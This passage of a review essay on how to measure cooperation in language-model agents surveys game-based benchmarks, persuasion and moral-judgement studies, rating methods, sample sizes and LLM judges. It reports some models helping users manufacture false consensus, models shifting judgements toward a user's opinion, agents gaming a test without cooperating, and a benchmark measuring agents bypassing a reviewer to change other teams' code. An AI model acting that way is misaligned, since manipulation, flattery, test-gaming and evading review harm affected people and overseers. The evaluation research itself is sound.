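It is also difficult to show that a property causes better outcomes. Tilli gives the example of agents that shared a resource for longer after considering what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues had also told those agents the sustainable limit, which may explain the improvement.

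Some outcomes also depend on how agents' choices fit together. For example, the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' study divided work better when their prompts contained different numbers. Testing a single agent can't reveal these effects, so researchers need to test whole groups, both to discover them and to check predictions.

### What simple games did predict

The best evidence that simple games predict behaviour in use comes from Kumar and colleagues. After their 41 models had played the six games, copies of each model worked together on scientific reports. Four small teams prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote up the results. The teams shared a budget, so one that spent too much could leave the others unable to finish. The data were artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers. They ran about 17,400 of these projects under 3,473 combinations of model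 and conditions.

The most consistent predictor was the O-Ring game, in which two groups of five players draw units from a shared pool to do their work. Each group's output depends on the product of its members' contributions, so one player who does nothing reduces it to zero. Players lose a point for each unit they draw, and each gains 20 points if both groups produce enough. If everyone draws 6 units, both groups succeed and each player earns 14 points. If everyone draws 10, both groups still succeed, but each player earns only 10 points. If everyone draws 5, both groups fail and each player loses 5 points.

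Models that drew more units produced worse reports. For each standard deviation above the average number of units drawn, predicted scores fell by 0.02 for accuracy, 0.16 for quality and 0.23 for completeness, all on scales from 0 to 1. These figures take into account each model's size, whether it was a reasoning model, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The game therefore seems to measure something beyond general ability. Models that avoid waste in the game plausibly also leave enough of the budget to finish a report. But drawing less is not always more cooperative, since groups fail below 6 units.

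The other games gave mixed results. Models that made more effort in the lowest-effort game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more to their own group in a public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, although the reports scored higher for quality. Taking more from a shared pool in one version of a game predicted much higher report quality, but taking more in a version that let players punish one another predicted much lower quality. Models probably behave similarly in both versions, which would make it hard for the analysis to separate the two effects.

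The evidence is also easy to overestimate, because each model has only one set of game results. The link between games and reports therefore rests on 41 models rather than 3,473 independent cases. The analysis uses eleven measures of each model and doesn't fully allow for this, so its estimates are probably less certain than they appear.

Changing the prompt is a more direct test because it compares each model with itself. Agents played the games more cooperatively when Kumar and colleagues told them to consider what others were thinking. In the science projects, the same instruction raised completeness by only 0.02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Training a model to do better in such games might therefore do little to improve its teamwork.

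The games are still useful for quick screening. Playing all six once typically took 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science project. Superficial changes to the games' wording also made no clear difference to how the models played. But teammates shared a goal, and none of the models was a leading one, so the study doesn't show whether the games can predict how a strong model will treat someone whose interests conflict with its user's.

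### Cooperation under pressure

In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tested whether models stay fair to other people when a user wants to win. They wrote ten scenarios about local politics, such as replacing parking spaces with protected bike lanes, each with four affected groups. When asked for a fair compromise, the two Claude models they tested got perfect scores for usefulness and for representing opposing views.

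The researchers then had seven models help one side persuade officials. The first request was for a strong speech that was open about another group's best objection. The second was for the sharpest possible framing, with brief caveats and less attention to opponents. The third was to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed. The table shows how well five models represented opposing views, on a scale from 1 to 5.

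| Model | Open advocacy | Brief caveats | False consensus | Refused or redirected false consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0% |
| Gemma 4B | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |

A test that used only the blatant request would have given Claude Haiku a perfect score and would not have shown how much the model left out when the request was subtler. Across all seven models, asking for brief caveats lowered the score for representing opposing views by 1.67 points and raised the score for helping with manipulation by 1.17 points.

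Part of this drop comes from the instructions, because the first request explicitly asked for an opposing concern and the second asked for less of that. A two-minute speech that concentrates on one side's case is also normal in politics, so the lower scores don't prove that the models were willing to deceive anyone. Exactly how far the scores fell is also uncertain, because there were only ten scenarios and the main judge was a Claude model.

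The behaviour was fairly easy to change. Shah and colleagues added an instruction to identify everyone affected, represent their concerns accurately and offer an honest alternative to manipulative requests. GPT-5.4's score for representing opposing views under the second request rose from 3.2 to 4.4. A model's score without such an instruction may therefore be a poor predictor of how it behaves in a product that includes one.

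### When the last argument wins

An agent that weighs competing interests should reach the same judgement whichever side it hears first. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, using 200 moral dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. They simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

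In 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended the action. Models tended to favour the reason given last. On average, this effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages, so a test that put both in one prompt would have largely missed it. Presenting the reasons together instead of separately changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases.

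These dilemmas have no clearly right answer, so small influences can easily change a model's choice. Some reversals may also be random, since the researchers didn't repeat the conversations enough to measure how often a model's answer changes when nothing else does. But random variation can't explain the consistent preference for the later reason.

The models were steadier in other ways. Irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, had no effect on their judgements. Telling the models the user's opinion moved the judgements of the GPT and Gemini models towards it by 2% to 6.5% on average, but had no significant effect on Claude's. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the way researchers ask for a judgement can also affect the verdict, including whether a model blames the person telling the story.

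Tennant and colleagues tested advice to one user, not mediation. But order mattered most in their study when the messages were separate, and people in a dispute usually make their cases in separate messages. A mediator with the same tendency would favour whoever wrote last, and a test that gave it both cases at once could miss the problem.

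## How should cooperative intelligence be measured?

A sound programme for measuring cooperation starts by naming one ability to test and everyone whose interests count. Adding more games won't improve the measure unless that ability is chosen first. The tester then works out the best achievable result, varies the partners and the wording, and checks whether failures come from unwillingness or lack of skill. The tester also keeps some scenarios secret and compares the scores with results on real work.

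### Naming the ability and the people affected

Cooperation is too broad to test directly, so a test needs to target a specific ability, such as finding an agreement that leaves nobody worse off when preferences are private. Testing this ability requires parties with different preferences, a way to ask about those preferences, and a known outcome if the parties fail to agree.

A precise definition also helps testers spot faulty scenarios. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) reduces the prisoner's dilemma to three properties. Both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and one party's advantage from defecting comes at the other's expense. A story about two companies sharing patents is a prisoner's dilemma only if it has all three properties, and a tester can check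 this without assigning numbers to the payoffs.

The tester should also decide whose outcomes count before seeing any results, since sellers who fix prices cooperate well if only their own outcomes count. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) includes outsiders in its test. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate tasks in the same body of code. A scripted reviewer must approve changes to anything they don't own, and some services belong to teams that never take part. Nobody tells the agents to help each other or to bypass the reviewer. Alice might help Bob finish sooner by changing another team's settings, so the test also measures the harm such favours cause.

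### Choosing a date

Suppose an assistant has to find a workshop date for four colleagues. If they don't agree on a date, there is no workshop and each of them gets 2 points, for a total of 8. With the best date, they get 24 points in total, so the attainable gain is 16.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Total | Share of attainable gain | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0% | 2 |
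| Monday | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 50% | 2 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 100% | 6 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 23 | 94% | 0 |

Wednesday scores 15 of the 16 points, but it is not a mutual gain because Dev gets 0 points instead of the 2 he would have had without an agreement. Monday scores much lower, but it is a mutual gain because Ana gains 8 points and nobody loses any.

The wrong assistant can therefore get the higher average. An assistant that always chose Wednesday would score 94%, while one that chose Tuesday in 85% of episodes and Monday in the rest would score 92.5%, although it never made anyone worse off. A tester should report how often someone ends up below their fallback, as well as the share of the gain and the worst-off person's result. Of these measures, only the share of the gain requires adding one person's points to another's.

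The value of the fallback, having no workshop, matters as much as the values of the dates. If the fallback were worth 0 to everyone, Wednesday would leave Dev no worse off and would count as a mutual gain. The test should also include cases in which every date is worse than the fallback for at least one person, so that an assistant can't do well just by pushing people to agree.

### How well could anyone do?

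It's easy to find the best of three dates, but most tests are too complicated to find the best possible result. One solution is to use the score of simple programs as the ceiling, as Yadav and colleagues did. *CooperBench* (2026), a set of software tasks, compares two agents that each add one feature with a single agent that adds both. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as the single agent. Without that comparison, the low score might only have meant that the programming was hard.

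Comparing an agent's score with a theoretical maximum is less useful if its partners make that maximum unreachable. Smith and colleagues found an average score of 0.43 out of 1 in the Concordia contest, which may reflect poor agents, uncooperative partners or both.

A human baseline shows whether a model cooperates more or less than the people it might replace. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people, but that figure comes from one-shot games, while the models played ten rounds and so had more reason to cooperate.

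The last round allows a fairer comparison, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds, according to the studies Affonso cites. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it cooperated 56% of the time overall. Ideally, people would play the same game as the models, with the same instructions and partners.

### Varying the test and explaining failures

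In the date test, one version of Dev might state his preferences immediately, another might answer only direct questions, and a third might exaggerate. The assistant should face all three, sometimes as part of the majority and sometimes as a lone newcomer, as in Concordia. The tester should also change the story while keeping the payoffs the same, for example by replacing the workshop with a delivery or a family dinner.

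If an experiment changes several things at once, you can't tell which of them mattered. *COOP²* (2026) avoids this by testing all 36 combinations of two environments, three models, three ways of communicating and two team sizes, with five runs of each. Five runs reveal little about any one combination, but averages over many combinations can show the effect of a larger team or a leader.

An assistant that chooses Wednesday might not care about Dev, might not have asked him, or might have added up the points badly. Three further versions of the test would help to separate these explanations:

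- The assistant receives everyone's points from the start, so it doesn't need to ask.
- Its instructions say that nobody may end up worse off than without a date.
- Both changes apply together.

An assistant that fails even with both changes probably lacks the skill to compare the dates. If the instruction alone is enough for it to succeed, the assistant was able to do the task but didn't treat Dev's loss as decisive. This comparison follows the same logic as Yadav and colleagues' experiment, in which software took over either the requests or the replies.

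### Scoring agents when partners matter

In a game with partners, an agent's score depends on the other agents. Tewolde and colleagues therefore used three measures, each based on a different assumption about the population. A small made-up tournament shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Three programs play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects). Each row gives one program's points against each partner, including a copy of itself.

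| Program | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Average | Average with a second tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | 9 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Always defect | 12 | 30 | 10 | 17.3 | 16.0 |

The simplest measure is the average payoff in cross-play. By this measure the defector wins, mainly because it gets 30 points from the program that always cooperates. But tit-for-tat wins if someone enters a second copy of it, although no program has changed its behaviour. An average is therefore meaningful only for a stated population, and a company can distort it by entering several similar models.

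Elo ratings, which come from chess, use wins and losses. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the higher scorer wins each match in the tournament, the defector beats the other two programs, tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator. Those two draw with each other, so they get the same Elo rating. Elo also counts both 20–20 and 10–10 as draws, even though both players gain more from the first.

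Even with real agents, rankings can depend heavily on the ranking method. Smith and colleagues ranked the Concordia entries by Elo and four other methods. In the round before the final, the eventual winner placed anywhere from second to thirteenth across the five methods.

Replicator dynamics let successful agents spread through a population. In the simplest version, an agent's new share of the population is its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. Suppose half the population cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and half defects. If cooperators average 1 point and defectors average 2, the overall average is 1.5. The cooperators' share falls to 0.5 × 1/1.5, or 1/3, after one step, to 1/6 after two and to 1/21 after three. Tewolde and colleagues ran a slower rule for 1,000 steps. In this example, its first step would reduce the cooperators' share only to about 47.5%.

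In the ten-round tournament, the simple rule eventually favours tit-for-tat. When the strategies start with equal shares, the defector spreads at first by exploiting unconditional cooperators. As they become rarer, it earns less than tit-for-tat and dies out.

Deviation ratings, the method of Marris and colleagues, address the problem of duplicate entries. The method supposes an adviser who recommends a program to each of two users, sometimes at random but in a coordinated way. Neither user should be able to do better by committing to one program beforehand. Many sets of recommendations meet this condition, and each is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. The method picks the one in which such commitments lose the most. A program's rating is what a user would gain by committing to it, so ratings are never above zero.

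In the tournament, the adviser would recommend tit-for-tat to both users one time in nine and the defector to both the rest of the time. Users who follow this advice average 11.1 points. A user who committed to tit-for-tat or the defector instead would average 10.2 points, and one who committed to the unconditional cooperator would average 2.2, so the ratings are −0.9, −0.9 and −8.9. Adding copies of any program would not change these ratings. Marris and colleagues also proved that if one program never does worse than another, it can't get a lower rating.

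Despite these useful properties, the rating doesn't measure mutual gain. Tit-for-tat and the defector get the same rating, although two users of tit-for-tat would get 20 points each and two users of the defector only 10 each. In CoopEval's games with contracts, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 1.06 on the scale where 1 is full cooperation, and Claude averaged 0.56, yet both had an average deviation rank of 3.2.

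All four methods also rank an agent by its own success, but a test of cooperation should report its partners' payoffs too. In the tournament, tit-for-tat's partners average 17.3 points and the defector's partners average 6.3, a difference that the defector's own average doesn't show.

### Ability profiles

A total score is a poor guide to how an agent will handle a new task, because it doesn't show what the agent found difficult. To address this, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. They then estimate a model's ability on each scale from its success at each level of demand.

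For example, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is higher than the average demand, but it will probably fail because the task needs 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 63 tasks. Predictions based on these demands were more accurate than those from methods that directly used the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

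Their social scale mostly concerns understanding what others believe. In one classic question, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. The model has no partner here who can refuse to answer or change their mind. In a negotiation, the difficulty also depends on the other party.

Smith and colleagues built profiles for interactive tests. The demands they used were the skills a scenario seemed to need, the type of situation, and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. The profiles generally predicted an agent's scores on other data better than the agent's average score did, but for some agents they did worse. The researchers published a profile only if its predictions explained at least 35% of the variation in the agent's scores.

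A low rating in a profile can also reflect unwillingness rather than inability. An agent that never confronts free-riders will score low on discouraging antisocial behaviour, even if it knows how to do it. The profile should therefore use results from versions of the test in which the agent has clear instructions to try.

### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose one model cooperates in 60% of episodes and another in 70%. A formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, gives the number of episodes a tester needs. If each model plays its own independent episodes, the number per model is

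(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350.

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real one. Smaller differences need far more data, with about 1,470 episodes per model needed to tell 60% from 65%. With 20 episodes per model, a tester could reliably detect only a gap about as large as the one between 30% and 70%.

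Testing both models in the same scenarios with the same partners requires fewer episodes, because the tester can compare the models case by case. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third, which would bring 350 episodes down to about 235. The episodes should also cover many scenarios, since repeating one scenario 350 times gives a precise result for that scenario only.

Rounds within an episode shouldn't be counted as separate episodes, because a model that stops cooperating after one betrayal may defect in every later round. Ten rounds of one episode therefore contain much less information than ten separate episodes. If the correlation between rounds is 0.5, 35 episodes of ten rounds provide about as much information as 64 independent observations, not 350. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error up to three times as large on real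 tests.

Rounds within a game are not independent, so one way to analyze them is to treat each whole game as a unit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with data on 19,161 pairs of players and 344,898 transitions from one round to the next. It estimates the uncertainty in its results by repeatedly drawing whole pairs at random from the data. Treating the transitions as independent would have inflated the sample size 18-fold.

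Agents who talk to one another also influence one another, so eight groups of eight agents give 8 independent results rather than 64. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after, and their answers changed more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no discussion. The extra change was small, about 0.18 points per trait, and copies that spent the time writing alone changed almost as much.

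*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of those models only, not of models in general. Yadav and colleagues compared cooperation and capability across eight models, and with that few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Affonso's 25 models form 300 pairs, and if all the models were equally cooperative, a 5% significance threshold would still flag about 15 pairs as different on average. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for this and calculates the sample size a test needs. Many researchers still skip such steps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors that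 are 40% to 60% too small.

### Can models write the scenarios?

Hundreds of episodes need many different scenarios, which are slow to write by hand. Chan and colleagues were among the first to have a language model write cooperation problems. They asked GPT-3 for 400 prisoner's dilemmas, and paid reviewers rejected 66% of them. A common fault was an incoherent explanation of why a party would want to defect. People also found the task hard, and the researchers rejected 34 of 80 human-written prisoner's dilemmas, many of which were other games, such as Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

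Checking the stories proved even harder than writing them. When Chan and colleagues reviewed a sample of 20 prisoner's dilemmas themselves, they disagreed with the paid reviewers on 85% of them. If the same proportion of the 136 accepted stories were faulty, only about 20 of the original 400 would be sound. A model that "defects" in a faulty story may be making the sensible choice for everyone.

Today's models are much better writers, and Cobben and colleagues used one to produce the stories in GT-HarmBench. But a well-written story can still have the wrong incentives. It is safer to start with the payoffs and have a model write a story around them. Someone who hasn't seen the payoffs can then work out from the story what each party would prefer. If the answers don't match the payoffs, the story should be discarded. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by having a program generate the rules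 of their simulated worlds, so they always knew what each action would do.

### Can models judge the results?

The date test doesn't need a judge, because the chosen date determines everyone's points. Open-ended conversations are harder to score, and researchers increasingly use models to do it. In Concordia, a language model assigned the scores that determined the rankings.

Errors by the judge make real differences between models harder to detect. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of cooperative episodes but also labels 20% of uncooperative ones as cooperative. True cooperation rates of 60% and 70% would then appear as 62% and 69%. Detecting this smaller gap would take about 720 episodes per model instead of 350.

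If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct for them. In this example, (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) gives the true rate of 60%. But the correction fails if the judge makes more errors about some models than about others. This could happen in CoopEval, where GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning of most of the models, including its own. Using a judge from another company, or several judges, would help to reveal any such bias.

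A judge's accuracy can also vary greatly from one question to another. Chan and colleagues had a later version of GPT-3 check 30 stories about punishment. On one pair of questions, it accepted 16 stories, all correctly, while human reviewers accepted 25 and were wrong about 4. On another set of four questions, it accepted 27 stories and missed all 4 faulty ones. Testers should therefore check a judge separately on each question it answers.

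### Keeping a test useful

A test becomes less informative once developers train models to pass it. *CooperBench* is meant to both measure and improve agents, and suggests that rewarding success on its tasks could teach coordination. This may well work, but a high score would then no longer show whether the agent can coordinate on other tasks. Malenfant's agents, for example, found a way to succeed without helping each other.

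Secret scenarios reduce this risk but don't remove it, since repeated scoring reveals what a test rewards, as the Concordia contest suggests. A developer could use one set of scenarios for training and another for frequent checks, and have an outside group run a third set, but only rarely. Publishing the third set after use would let other researchers inspect it, but a new set would then be needed.

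Old results also stop applying when companies release new models. In Affonso's tests, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that replaces the model behind its negotiating agent should test the new one, even if the developer and product name are the same.

The last check is whether scores predict anything outside the test. *The Helpful Agent Problem* combines small artificial projects, which allow precise measurement, with feature requests from real open-source software, which it adapted from *CooperBench*. It ran each model on 200 of these more realistic tasks. For a scheduling assistant, the equivalent would be comparing its scores on the date test with how often real groups keep the dates it finds and how often someone like Dev objects.

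### Who pays for and runs the tests?

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists measuring cooperation-relevant capabilities as a high-priority area for grants. It strongly prefers applicants to use the best current evaluation methods, such as those researchers use to test for dangerous capabilities. It sponsored the Concordia contest with Google DeepMind, and staff of both organisations helped write the resulting paper.

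CoopEval had a wider range of funders, including the foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the German research ministry and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Anthropic and Microsoft have run their own experiments on markets and teams of agents, and university researchers have produced many of the other tests.

Developers can test unreleased models and run experiments that few universities could afford, but they also choose which results to publish about their own products. Outside researchers have less access and often smaller budgets. Smith and colleagues, for example, chose a small model partly because of cost. Fixing the design before seeing any results, as Smith and colleagues did with their skill labels, is a partial safeguard against bias.
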